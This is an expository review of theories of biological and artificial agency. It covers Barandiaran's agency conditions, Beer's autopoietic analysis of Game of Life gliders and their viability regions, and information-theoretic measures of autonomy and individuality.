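A gliding bird meets all three conditions. It is a self-maintaining organism, its wing movements change how the wind carries it, and gliding towards food helps to keep it alive. It remains an agent even if it keeps its wings still for ten seconds, because the third equation only has to apply some of the time. A paper aeroplane in the same wind does not meet the individuality condition.

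The definition has trouble with a bird that glides into a window pane. It counts a change in the coupling as adaptive if the change *contributes* to the bird's maintenance, but this change kills the bird. Strictly, then, the bird was not an agent for that coupling, and its apparent mistake was not an action. Barandiaran and colleagues can't have intended this, because they introduced norms as something an agent can fail to meet. The short version of the definition handles this case better because it requires only that the organisation be *capable* of adaptive regulation.

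A robot that only drives around an arena and avoids walls does not meet the definition, because nothing it does keeps its battery charged. The vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger is harder to exclude. Its charge keeps the program and the wheels running, the program steers the wheels, and the wheels take the machine back to the charger. Each process depends on another and enables another, and each would stop if isolated from the rest. Docking changes the machine's coupling with the mains in a way that keeps all these processes going. The vacuum cleaner therefore literally meets the definition of an agent with respect to that coupling.

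Barandiaran and colleagues would presumably object that a designer chose the voltage at which the machine turns back, since they say that systems which satisfy only norms imposed from outside are not models of agency. But the wheels would stop without charge whatever the designer wanted, and the clause on adaptive change doesn't specify who must set the threshold. A better objection is that a flat battery only stops the machine and leaves its parts intact. This objection would work only if the definition required the network to maintain its components as well as its processes, as Maturana and Varela's original definition did.

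Barandiaran and colleagues say that their definition is incomplete. One of their open questions concerns reflexes, which can protect an organism even though they run independently of most of it. They also describe an ideal definition, which one could apply almost automatically to a natural system, or to a model with unlabeled variables, to determine the boundary between system and environment, the norms, and whether the system is an agent. The 2009 paper offers nothing close to this.

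### No convergence by 2026

Later reviews agree that an agent is a system with goals in an environment, but they agree on little else. Some writers claim that organisms really are agents, while others only find it useful to treat them as if they were. In this second sense, a biologist might explain that a rat kills a malformed pup because she "knows" it won't survive.

Philosophers of biology also use "agent" in at least four senses. A *minimal* agent does things, as a rat does when it moves its own paw but not when a scientist moves it. An *intelligent* agent, in the sense used in AI, senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response. A *rational* agent, in economics, chooses consistently enough to be described as maximising something. An *intentional* agent acts on beliefs and desires. The AI sense comes closest to what people mean when they call organisms agents, but it also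 covers thermostats, single cells in a body and the immune system. It therefore misses whatever is special about whole organisms, which the autonomous network of 2009 was supposed to capture.

*Biological agency* doubts that evolutionary biology needs the concept of agency. It finds no empirical support for the claim that organisms have an agency that physiology, development and natural selection cannot explain. This objection is serious for people who make that claim, but less serious for Barandiaran and colleagues, who wanted to explain agency by the mechanisms that produce it. A bacterium could meet their definition without giving evolutionary biologists anything new to study.

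In AI, the complaints of the 1990s about definitions of "agent" have returned. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) revisits that decade's definitions and proposes speaking of degrees of "agenticness". *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) reports that researchers still do not agree on a definition and that many of the definitions are hard to measure. It suggests that "agent" may often be a convenient way for people to interpret a system.

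Later papers use both a strict and a loose version of the three conditions. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) keeps the strict version, in which a system has to individuate itself, and uses it to compare natural agency with the operation of language models. It also develops the idea that a mesh of habits can sustain an agent's identity, so that actions can serve more than biological survival. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) adopts the conditions for a typology of AI systems, but defines them more loosely: individuality is existing as a distinct entity, asymmetry is initiating actions independently, and normativity is following specific goals or objectives. A thermostat arguably meets all three of these conditions. The loose definitions also reintroduce the undefined words "action" and "goal", which Barandiaran and colleagues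 had set out to replace.

Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, treats the disagreement as data. On this view, calling something an agent is a way of compressing a description of it, and each field compresses in whatever way helps its own predictions. Hallgren's example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest route through a maze to food. A developmental biologist sees goal-directed behaviour, a cognitive scientist may deny that there is any agent, and a computer scientist sees optimisation without one. A control theorist needs only feedback, which Hallgren writes as

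dρᵢ/dt = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σ(ρⱼ − ρᵢ).

Here ρᵢ is the density of living material in tube i, ρᵢ* is its target density, and the sum runs over the neighbouring tubes. The constants α and β set how strongly the tube corrects towards its target and how fast material spreads between tubes. Hallgren says the model predicts convergence on the best paths, but this requires targets that differ between the good route and the dead ends. If every tube has the same target, every tube settles at the same density and no path stands out. Hallgren relates the targets to the available nutrients, but the equation does not determine them. Whether the slime mould meets the normativity condition depends on whether it sets the targets itself.

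Hallgren also tabulates which features six fields treat as necessary in their models: behavioural economics, evolutionary theory, developmental biology, AI and robotics, control theory and cognitive science. All six require goal-directedness and limits on computation. Four require memory, and only cognitive science requires a capacity to model other minds. But the goals differ between fields, such as fitness in evolutionary theory and a set point in control theory. Hallgren's table doesn't include self-production or self-made boundaries.

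In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) give up the search for a canonical definition. They propose seven capacities that come in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A system's profile of capacities shows what kind of agent it is. This handles differences of degree much better than a yes-or-no test, and it explains why a motion-sensitive light switch seems to have hardly any agency.

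Chai and Railton, however, use "autonomy" to mean exercising the other capacities without external control, which is close to what Wooldridge and Jennings meant in 1995. Barandiaran and colleagues call a system autonomous if its processes sustain one another. Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the goals of current AI systems, but they don't make self-set goals a condition of agency. They grant some agency both to a sponge larva, which swims towards light and looks for a place to settle on a reef, and to a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the floor for dust. Their profiles measure what the larva and the vacuum cleaner can do, but have no dimension for the larva's need to keep making the body it acts with.

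## The glider in the Game of Life as a fully worked case, 2004 to 2025

The ideal definition that Barandiaran and colleagues described would work on a model with unlabelled variables. Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, has spent two decades on a smaller version of that task. His model consists only of squares that are on or off, with no labels such as "link" or "catalyst". The candidate for a self-producing system is a small moving pattern called a glider. Beer and two colleagues wrote down the glider's whole organisation and used it to calculate which surroundings the glider can survive.

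### The rule and the pattern

The mathematician John Conway invented the Game of Life, and Martin Gardner made it famous in *Scientific American* in 1970. Each cell of a square grid is either ON or OFF and has eight neighbours. All the cells change together at every step:

- An OFF cell turns ON if exactly three of its neighbours are ON.
- An ON cell stays ON if two or three of its neighbours are ON.
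- Every other cell is OFF at the next step.

A glider has five ON cells and alternates between two shapes, which Beer calls the wedge (left) and the rocket (right):

```
. ■ .         ■ . ■
. . ■    →    . ■ ■
■ ■ ■         . ■ .
```

One update turns this wedge into the rocket, one row lower. The wedge's top cell and the left end of its bottom row each have only one ON neighbour, so they turn OFF. The other three ON cells stay ON. Two OFF cells have exactly three ON neighbours and turn ON: the one directly above the left end of the bottom row and the one directly below its middle. After four updates the original wedge is back, one cell lower and one cell to the right.

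A 3 × 3 block of cells has 512 possible patterns. Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, checked them all and found 16 that behave like this: the wedge and the rocket, each in four orientations and two mirror images. The rule doesn't specify any of these patterns, but gliders form when the grid starts in a random state. Beer, in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, explains changes in glider density over time by how gliders form, persist and break up.

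People usually identify a glider with its five ON cells. In *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life*, Beer (2004) began to treat it as an autopoietic system, which also needs a boundary. The five ON cells produce the next shape only if the cells around them are OFF, so Beer includes every cell that touches an ON cell. Both of the glider's shapes therefore have 22 cells, 5 ON and 17 OFF. The outer OFF cells act as a membrane, because nothing outside can affect an ON cell without first changing one of them.

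### Cell states as molecules

Beer treats the update rule as the physics of a small universe and derives a chemistry from it. The components are the ON and OFF states, not the grid squares. A *process* takes the nine states in a 3 × 3 block and yields the next state of the central cell. It is a production if the cell turns ON, a destruction if it turns OFF, and a maintenance if it stays the same. One process enables another if its product is one of the nine states that the other uses at the next step. Gaul points out that, unlike in real chemistry, each component takes part in several reactions at once and lasts for only one step.

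In 2015 Beer used these definitions to write out the network of a glider on an otherwise empty grid. This is harder when the surroundings are occupied. For example, the cell above the left end of the wedge's bottom row has three ON neighbours inside the glider, but one of its eight neighbours lies outside. The cell turns ON if that neighbour is OFF, but stays OFF if the neighbour is ON, because it then has four ON neighbours. In 2020 Beer solved this with the *partial process*, which marks the outside state as unknown and allows both results.

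Beer and colleagues published the complete network in 2024. It has 352 processes, one for each of the 22 cells in each of the 16 patterns, and 5,912 links between them. By Gaul's breakdown, each pattern has on average three processes that keep an ON cell ON, two that turn an ON cell OFF, one that keeps an enclosed OFF cell OFF, and sixteen partial ones. None of the 352 is certain to turn a cell ON. Every new ON cell comes from a partial process, so the glider's renewal always depends on what is next to it.

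Of the 352 processes, 32 depend on others in the network but enable none. These involve "waste", the components that a glider sheds as it moves. Beer and colleagues leave them outside the closure, and without them the network has 320 processes and 5,608 links. This is a sensible answer to the difficulty with waste in the six-point test, because the glider makes its waste but doesn't need it to keep going.

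### Getting the shape back from the network

The network records which processes enable which, but it has no coordinates. Beer and colleagues use an algorithm to recover the glider's shape from it. For each process, the algorithm sorts the processes it enables into groups whose members are consistent with the same product and can fit together in space. It then merges groups that share processes until no more can merge. This leaves 16 arrangements, which match the 16 glider patterns.

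An *interaction graph* treats each arrangement as a single state of the glider and combines all the links between any two arrangements into one arrow. It shows every way the glider can change and still be a glider, which is its cognitive domain in Maturana and Varela's sense. Beer had already obtained the same graph in 2014 by testing every possible set of immediate surroundings on a computer.

The agreement supports Maturana and Varela's claim that a system's organisation determines its cognitive domain. But it is less surprising than it sounds, because each process comes with a map of the states around it, so much of the geometry was in the network from the start. The network's links also come from tracing what the partial processes do in different surroundings, which is close to what the interaction graph records. A list of a bacterium's chemical reactions contains no such maps, so nobody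 could reconstruct the bacterium's shape from it in this way.

### Six kinds of survivable disturbance

A glider's 22 cells have 24 cells immediately around them, which can be ON or OFF in 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 ways. Beer tried all of these on both shapes, with the rest of the grid empty. The wedge survives 72,440 of them and the rocket 22,496, so 99.57% are fatal to the wedge and 99.87% to the rocket. The survivable ones fall into six classes, which Beer names by colour:

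| Class | Change of shape | Direction of travel | Surroundings in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Wedge to rocket | Unchanged | 8,320 |
| Grey | Rocket to wedge | Unchanged | 15,456 |
| Blue | Wedge to wedge | Unchanged | 21,112 |
| Brown | Wedge to rocket | Reversed | 8,192 |
| Orange | Wedge to rocket | Reversed | 34,816 |
| Green | Rocket to rocket | Turned through a right angle | 7,040 |

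The black and grey classes include empty surroundings and don't change what the glider would have done. Two surroundings belong to the same class if they have the same effect on the glider, up to rotation and reflection, even if they look different to an observer.

Beer derives each class from the rule. To survive a brown disturbance, the wedge must become a rocket in which the cell above the left end of the old bottom row is OFF. That cell already has three ON neighbours, so it will turn ON, and the glider will not turn back, unless the cell's one outside neighbour is also ON. Similar conditions on the other cells leave 8,192 surroundings in the class. For a black disturbance, the same outside cell must be OFF, because the cell it touches has to turn ON.

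A glider changes course only if its surroundings contain at least two separate clusters of ON cells. A single glider can't provide both. Two gliders that meet on an otherwise empty grid can therefore destroy each other, or overlap for a while without effect, but neither can deflect the other. However, Beer found a case in which two gliders changed each other's course with the help of extra ON cells and then travelled on together.

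The number of classes depends on the point of view. An observer can see a glider turn round, but Beer notes that the glider has no way of determining its own orientation, since a wedge pointing north responds the same way as one pointing south. If orientation and mirror images don't count, the glider has only two states, and black, brown and orange become a single class because all three turn a wedge into a rocket.

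### How long the survivors last

A glider that survives one step may not survive the next. Beer took the 72,440 surroundings that a wedge survives and let each develop by the rule of the game. Only 4,458 of the gliders were intact after two steps, 2,362 after five, and 2,241 beyond ten. From the third step on, the survivors met only black and grey disturbances. Most of the sequences that look possible on the interaction graph never happen, because the surroundings follow the same rule as the glider and the glider disturbs them in turn.

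The glider's interaction with its environment is a concrete case of structural coupling. In these trials, different histories never led to the same state at the same step, so an observer who knew how a glider started could tell from its current state and step which classes of disturbance it had met, and in what order. Histories are richer when more of the grid is occupied. One glider went through blue, brown, grey and two more blue disturbances before it broke up. Beer (2019), in *Bittorio revisited*, combined the glider's interaction graph with a similar graph for its environment to work out every possible glider life in universes small enough to analyse fully.

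### The viability region, cell by cell

When a glider moves, it takes over some of the 24 surrounding cells, and the next states of those cells depend partly on a further ring of 32. Beer and colleagues therefore define the viability region over 22 + 24 + 32 = 78 cells, which have 2⁷⁸ possible configurations, or about 3 × 10²³. They sort these into three sets:

- 183,360,743,800,832 hold a central glider that will still exist at the next step.
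- 143,876,619,822,432,256 hold a central glider that won't.
- The rest, all but about one in two million, hold no central glider.

The first two sets make up the viability region, and the second is its boundary. Dividing the first number by the sum of the first two gives 0.00127, so about 0.13% of the configurations that hold a glider preserve it, or one in 786. (One wedge and one rocket fit the same 22-cell outline, and each leaves 56 cells free, so there should be 2 × 2⁵⁶ configurations with a glider. The published counts add up to about 0.04% less, which is too little to affect the percentage.)

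The figure gives every configuration of the surrounding cells equal weight, as if a coin toss had set each cell, so it does not measure how often gliders die in practice. A real run soon thins out into scattered patterns, and a glider with nothing in its way lasts forever.

The glider's limit of viability is intrinsic. If the limit is extrinsic, meaning a modeller has chosen it, the model's equations may push a state on the boundary back inside. A glider on its boundary never comes back, because a configuration belongs to the boundary only if the glider disappears at the next step. The glider also has no fixed list of Ashby's essential variables, because different cells matter for different transitions, and some of those cells belong to the environment.

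### What the glider cannot detect

Suppose a wedge has the same 24 OFF cells around it as it would on an empty grid, but a row of three ON cells lies parallel to its bottom row, centred below it, with two empty rows in between. At the next step the wedge's ON cells turn into a normal rocket, but the middle cell of the empty row next to the three ON cells also turns ON. That cell is part of the rocket's boundary and must be OFF, so by Beer and colleagues' definition the glider is now dead. One step later the pattern visibly breaks up.

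In the first step, the 22 cells and the 24 around them were in the same states as they were for a safe glider, and the glider's own cells changed in the same way. Beer and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea, in Di Paolo's account of adaptivity, that a living system responds to how close it is to its limit of viability. The example shows that a system can have such a limit without being able to detect it. But Di Paolo never said that every autopoietic system is adaptive, so a glider that isn't adaptive doesn't contradict him.

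Beer had made a different reply to Di Paolo in 2014. Each disturbance a glider survives leaves it in a particular state, and that state affects what it can survive next. A glider in its wedge shape can survive more than three times as many surroundings as one in its rocket shape. Beer regards such differences as implicit valuations, and argues that a system's ordinary dynamics can make it adaptive without any additional mechanism. But on an open grid the glider alternates between these shapes at every step whether or not danger is near, so it does nothing to improve its chances of survival.

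### How much damage counts as death

The glider's viability region depends on what counts as death, which the rule of the game doesn't define. Beer and colleagues count any disruption of the organisation as death. They acknowledge that both the interior and the boundary of the region would change if a glider counted as surviving whenever it re-formed immediately afterwards.

The simplest stable pattern in the game is the block, a 2 × 2 square of ON cells. If somebody turns one of its cells OFF, that cell has three ON neighbours, so it turns ON again at the next step. One can say that the block repaired itself, or that it died and another formed in the same place. Von Kamp and Zeleny disagreed in the same way about a membrane with a gap. The mathematics is exact under either description, but it gives no reason to prefer one.

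Gaul makes a similar point about which patterns belong to the system. An observer who has watched a pattern go through a sequence of shapes can always suppose that the sequence is part of a longer one not yet seen. Gaul includes only the shapes that occur in empty surroundings, with their rotations and reflections, and says that such stipulations are arbitrary with respect to the theory of autopoiesis.

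### Whether a glider produces anything

A glider crosses the grid without moving or creating any squares, much as a wave crosses a pond without carrying the water along. One can therefore object that the glider produces nothing and is only a shape that appears in successive places.

In March 1993, long before Beer's first paper, Barry McMullin asked readers of The Observer (1993), an email forum on autopoiesis, to identify the structure, organisation and boundary of three patterns in the Game of Life and to say whether each was autopoietic. The patterns were the block, the glider and the blinker, a row of three ON cells that flips between horizontal and vertical. The Observer printed the replies later that month. Conor Doherty thought the block was "more like a rock", with nothing equivalent to a metabolism, but accepted the other two as autopoietic "informatically". Randy Whitaker, the editor,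 rejected all three because such a pattern "does not reproduce its components" and relies on a computer, or on somebody's mind, to keep it going. Hans-Erik Nissen, another reader, quoted a 1979 passage in which Varela contrasted the 1974 model with Conway's game. Varela complained that people who studied the game were interested in reproduction and evolution and took the identity of the patterns for granted.

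Beer answers Varela's complaint directly, since his work is entirely about the identity of the glider. The answer to Whitaker depends on what counts as a component. The glider doesn't make the grid squares, but Beer treats the states of the squares as the components. Each state lasts for one step, and the update rule has to generate the next one from the nine states in and around that square. The glider's states are arranged so that the rule keeps generating the states of a glider, including the OFF states of its boundary. The computer runs the rule, but it runs the same rule for every pattern, and most patterns don't last. Its role is like that of physics for a bacterium, which doesn't make the laws of chemistry it depends on.

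This reply works, but it treats an OFF cell that stays OFF as the product of a process, which makes staying the same a kind of production. By that standard the block also counts as autopoietic. Gaul gives its organisation as 16 processes with 100 links and treats it as one of the simplest autopoietic networks, although a block in empty surroundings never changes. Maturana and Varela had contrasted living systems with crystals, whose components keep their places. The block resembles a crystal, except that each of its ON cells stays ON only while at least two of the others do. The bacterium was such a good example of autopoiesis because its components turn over, whereas the only turnover in the block is the program replacing each state with an identical one.

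### Larger neighbourhoods and continuous space

Gaul's thesis extends the method to a family of cellular automata called Larger than Life, which Kellie Evans introduced in the 1990s. A cell's next state depends on the proportion of ON cells in a square block centred on it, including the cell itself. The block measures 2ρ + 1 cells on each side. An OFF cell turns ON if the proportion lies within one range, and an ON cell stays ON if it lies within another. The Game of Life is the case ρ = 1, where a cell turns ON at 3/9 and stays ON at 3/9 or 4/9. Under a rule with ρ = 5, each block has 121 cells, and 34 to 45 of them must be ON for the central cell to turn ON. Like the Game of Life, this rule has blocks and blinkers. It also has travelling patterns called bugs, some of which have a hole in the middle called a stomach.

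The networks grow quickly with the neighbourhood:

| Pattern | ρ | Processes | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 1 | 16 | 100 |
| Blinker | 1 | 30 | 306 |
| Glider | 1 | 352 | 5,912 |
| Block | 3 | 100 | 3,364 |
| Blinker | 5 | 510 | 116,910 |
| Bug with a four-step cycle | 5 | 1,539 | 137,323 |

The bug's size gives it some protection, because an edge process that takes in many outside cells can tolerate more arrangements of them. But much of the bug lies too deep for anything outside to affect it within one step, so it is rigid and can only go through one fixed sequence of shapes. Its eight rotations and reflections form eight separate organisations, whereas suitable surroundings can take a glider from any of its 16 states to any other in at most four steps. Gaul attributes the rigidity partly to the decision to include only shapes that occur in empty surroundings.

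As ρ increases, one can shrink the grid so that a pattern stays the same size but gains resolution. Marcus Pivato proved in 2007 that the rules approach a limit in continuous space, called RealLife. Beer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was unclear what a network of processes should become when the processes form a continuum. Gaul's 2025 thesis proposed a *graphon*, an object that mathematicians use as the limit of ever larger networks. The thesis gives evidence that the discrete networks converge to such limits, and provides algorithms for deriving interaction graphs and viability regions from them. It also starts from an organisation and derives the rules under which it could exist.

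Evans proved that blocks and blinkers exist at every size. The evidence for bugs with stomachs, the most lifelike patterns, is only computational. Time in RealLife still advances in steps, and Gaul says a universe more like ours would need, among other things, continuous time and thermodynamics.

### When a simulated cell is dead

Biologists who simulate real cells also have to decide when a cell has died, and McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2025), in *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology*, find almost no consistency in how they do it. In some tumour models, tissue dies when oxygen falls below a critical level. In one simulation of *E. coli* colonies exposed to antibiotics, a cell dies when a hole in its wall exceeds a certain size. Models of apoptosis, in which a cell dismantles itself, often represent death as a steady state with a positive concentration of caspases, the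 enzymes that do the dismantling, without specifying how much is fatal. Models of whole populations usually include an explicit rule for death, because the program must specify what happens to the other cells after one dies.

A damaged cell may be heading towards a healthy steady state but cross a fatal limit on the way, so looking only at the final steady state can wrongly suggest that it survives. McShaffrey and colleagues describe a method for finding the states from which this happens. The method is to find a point where the cell's path would just touch the viability boundary and then turn back inside, and to run the equations backwards from there. If the path forward from that point leads to lasting survival, the curve traced backwards separates states that recover from states that die. With several interacting cells, similar curves separate cases according to which cell dies first.

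All of this takes the fatal limit as given. McShaffrey and colleagues propose to explain where the limit comes from by starting with the glider and working up through Larger than Life, particle models and reaction-diffusion systems (chemicals that react as they spread) to whole cells. Their case for stating death conditions openly is strong and doesn't depend on the glider. The programme for deriving those conditions is much more speculative. Even the glider, with 22 cells and one known rule, has a viability region of about 144 quadrillion configurations.

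Biological evidence supports the idea that death depends on a network's ability to keep renewing itself. A cell can recover after the outer membranes of its mitochondria become porous if enough mitochondria survive to repopulate it. Biologists used to think such a cell was already committed to apoptosis, and defining death by a threshold on porous membranes would have counted it as dead too early. McShaffrey and colleagues concede that even a simulation of all the matter in a cell would leave open what to count as a process, and which processes the cell can't do without. For example, neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, stay active for a while after throwing out their own DNA to trap microbes, so even gene expression may not be indispensable.

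## Information measures of autonomy and individuality, from 2006

Beer could write out the glider's whole organisation because he knew the rule of its universe. A biologist usually has only measurements, such as a weekly count of each species in a pond. From 2006, Nils Bertschinger, Eckehard Olbrich, Nihat Ay and Jürgen Jost, at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences in Leipzig, worked out definitions of closure and autonomy for such data. They divide the data into a system and an environment, and ask how well each predicts what the system does next.

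### Measuring uncertainty with coins

The *entropy* of a variable X measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none.

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. It is I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the entropy left in X once one knows Y. Suppose Ann tosses a fair coin and Ben reports the result. The report and the toss share 1 bit if Ben is always right, and 0.53 bits if he is wrong one time in ten.

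*Conditional mutual information* measures what Y adds for somebody who already knows a third variable, Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) can be smaller or larger than I(X;Y). If Ben and Cara both report Ann's toss correctly, their reports share 1 bit, but somebody who saw the toss learns nothing about Cara's report from Ben's. If Ann instead tosses two coins and Ben reports only whether they match, his report alone carries no information about the first coin, but anybody who has seen the second coin can use his report to work out how the first landed.

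### Closure as prediction

Let S and E be the present states of the system and the environment, and let S′ be the system's next state. The information flow from the environment into the system is

J = I(S′;E|S).

A system is *informationally closed* if J = 0, which means that knowing the environment adds nothing to what can be predicted from the system's own state. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) point out in *The information theory of individuality* that closure doesn't require causal independence. For example, morning light affects a plant, but if the plant has an internal clock that keeps perfect time, an observer who can read the clock can predict what the plant will do just as well without looking at the sky.

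A system with no connection to its environment is closed too, but only trivially. Bertschinger and his co-authors therefore defined *non-trivial informational closure*, which is high when the environment does carry information about the system's next state but the system's present state already contains it:

NTIC = I(S′;E) − I(S′;E|S)

They hoped that this would capture "an abstract notion of 'modeling'" without anyone having to find a model inside the system.

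Biehl and Kanai (2020), in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, tested the idea on a system that can certainly be interpreted as containing a model. The system counts the heads and tails in repeated tosses of one coin, and a statistician could read the count as a belief about the coin's bias. Taking all past tosses into account, the system's NTIC equals the entropy of the count minus the entropy of one toss. For a fair coin, this is 0 after one toss, 0.5 bits after two, about 1 bit after four and about 3.4 bits after a hundred, and it keeps growing without limit. But J stays at 1 bit, because every toss changes the count in a way that the previous count didn't predict, so the system never becomes closed. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, accordingly treats NTIC as a complement to informational closure, not a replacement.

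It is also doubtful that the score measures modelling here. Biehl and Kanai fix the coin's bias in their calculation, so the count carries no information about the next toss. The count is a growing record of past tosses, similar to the record a turnstile keeps of visitors. Biehl and Kanai also found that a single-step version of the score can't show how much the system has learned from a toss, because that depends on the system's initial belief, which the score doesn't detect.

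### Four one-bit systems

Autonomy, in the measure that Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) proposed in *Autonomy*, requires more than closure. The environment must not determine what the system does next, and the system's own past must. With n for the time step and m for how far back one looks at the environment, the measure is

Aₘ = H(Sₙ₊₁ | Eₙ, …, Eₙ₋ₘ) − H(Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ, Eₙ, …, Eₙ₋ₘ).

The first term is the uncertainty about the system's next state given the environment's history. Biehl, in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), calls this term non-heteronomy. The second term is the uncertainty that remains if one also knows the system's present state. It has to be small for the system to count as self-determined. Their difference is the mutual information between successive states of the system, given the environment's history.

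Four one-bit systems show how the measure behaves. In each, the environment is a fresh toss of a fair coin at every step, and the system's bit starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability. All figures are in bits.

| Next state of the system | Uncertainty, knowing E | Uncertainty, knowing E and S | Autonomy A | Flow J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the environment's bit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Opposite of its own bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
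| Sum of both bits (with 1 + 1 = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss of another fair coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The copying bit scores 0 because the environment determines it. The coin also scores 0, because it is random. It is informationally closed, since the environment doesn't help to predict it.

The self-flipping bit has the highest autonomy possible for a single bit, and no information flows into it. But it produces nothing. Its memory cell exists from the start and doesn't decay, and flipping doesn't maintain it. A bit that never changes would also score 1. Bertschinger (2009), in a research report also called *Autonomy*, describes a close relationship between autonomy and memory, which fits this result, because a system scores highly by carrying its state forward. A bacterium does that by constantly rebuilding itself, but it would get the same score if it could carry its state forward without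 rebuilding anything. A working paper that preceded the 2008 article, by Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues, raised the question of whether autonomy could be a defining concept of life. It can't be if autonomy means a high value of A, because the flipping bit would then count as alive.

The score also depends on how the bit starts. If it always starts at 0, anybody can work out every later value. Both uncertainties are then 0, and so is the autonomy, although the rule hasn't changed. Albantakis notes that measurements taken from observed activity depend on the situations in which the agent is observed. One remedy is to set the states at random instead of observing them, which gives the flipping bit its score of 1 however it starts. Albantakis worked with small neural networks that had evolved to steer simulated agents through a navigation task, and used the agents' sensors in place of the environment.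 In a deterministic agent the second term is always 0, so the autonomy score measures how unpredictable the agent is to somebody who sees only its sensor readings.

### Sharing out the credit

Suppose S and E always start with the same value and both flip at every step. S′ can be predicted perfectly from E, so A = 0, but it can also be predicted perfectly from S alone, so I(S′;S) = 1. The data don't show whether S follows E, E follows S, or each flips independently of the other.

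For Bertschinger and colleagues, the right measure of autonomy depends on how the system and its environment influence each other. If the system can't influence the environment, they recommend conditioning on the environment's history, as A does. If the system fully controls the environment, they recommend ignoring that history and using I(S′;S), which later papers write as A*. If the two influence each other, a causal version of the measure is needed, which requires knowing how they interact. In the example, an experimenter could set E at random and leave S alone. If S still flips on time, S is causing its own flips.

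This doesn't help with the adding bit. Neither S nor E alone carries any information about the sum, just as Ben's report of a match carries none about the first coin. Bertschinger and colleagues call such interactions synergetic and say that one can't attribute the result to either side alone. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in a preprint also called *The Information Theory of Individuality*, connect all these quantities in one identity:

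A* + J = A + I(S′;E)

A* − A is therefore the non-trivial closure from 2006. It is +1 for the two bits that flip together and −1 for the adding bit.

*Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) proposes a measure related to A that is easier to use in practice. It fits a regression to the data and tests how much a variable's own past improves the prediction compared with external variables. *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018) describes a problem with any measure based on correlations over time. These correlations don't separate the system's contribution from the environment's, so it is hard to infer the boundary between the two from them.

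### Looking for individuals without a membrane

The definitions above take the division into S and E as given. Bertschinger and colleagues also tried their measure on gliders and on the 1974 model of autopoiesis. A glider doesn't stay on a fixed set of squares, so somebody has to decide at each step which squares belong to S.

David Krakauer and Jessica Flack of the Santa Fe Institute, working with three of the four Leipzig researchers, wanted to find the division between system and environment instead of assuming it. They imagine visitors to another planet who have a procedure for spotting individuals but know little about what kind of life to expect. In their view, membranes are one way of holding an individual together but do not define it. They define individuals as aggregates that carry information from their past into their future, and they expect individuality to come in degrees, to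 occur at any level, and to be nested, as cells are in a body. Ant colonies and viruses could therefore count as individuals. Krakauer and his colleagues relate this to Maturana's idea of a unified network of processes that produces itself, but their measures do not include production.

They sort individuals into types by splitting the information that S and E jointly carry about S′ into four parts. Researchers disagree about how to calculate these parts in general, but the one-bit systems are clear cases.

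| Part of the information | One-bit example | Types of individuality it counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the system | Flipping bit | Organismal, colonial |
| Only in the environment | Copying bit | Environmentally determined |
| In both | Two bits flipping in step | Organismal |
| In neither alone, but in the combination | Adding bit | Colonial, environmentally determined |

*Organismal individuality* is A*. It is high for something that contains a lot of information about its surroundings and a lot of its own. *Colonial individuality* is A, and Krakauer and colleagues associate it with microbes that regulate themselves through constant interaction with their surroundings. *Environmentally determined individuality* is J, which they write as nC. Their example is a vortex that a temperature gradient creates in a fluid.

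The biological labels are less settled than the mathematics. According to the 2014 preprint, colonies should have a high A* − A, but in 2020 the colonial measure is A itself, and a larger A makes A* − A smaller. The preprint also treats a high nC as a sign that the wrong unit was chosen, whereas in 2020 it indicates a third type of individual.

Their simulation has a system and an environment that can each be +1 or −1. The probability that the system is +1 at the next step is

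1 / (1 + exp(−2(δ + αs + βe + γse))),

where s and e are the present states, δ is a constant bias, and α, β and γ set the influence of the system's own state, the environment, and the two combined. With α = 1 and the others at 0, the system keeps its state 88% of the time, so A* is 0.47 bits. A large γ alone makes it a slightly noisy version of the adding bit. Colonial individuality is then high, and organismal individuality disappears unless α is also large. If the environment has a memory of its own, a large β produces high A* with low A and low nC, because the system's state now reflects the environment's and so predicts its influence.

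To find a boundary, one adds variables to the system and checks whether its individuality rises. But Krakauer and colleagues prove that A and A* never fall when the system grows. Two flipping bits on opposite sides of the world together have an A* of 2, more than either has alone, and the whole universe scores at least as high as anything in it. They therefore concede that their measures can't fix a precise boundary without a penalty for size. They leave that penalty and a search algorithm to future work, so the procedure for the visitors to another planet doesn't yet exist. In their 2014 preprint, they also admit that information theory "allows for great generality but forfeits mechanism".

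### Groups of species, single cells and exact copies

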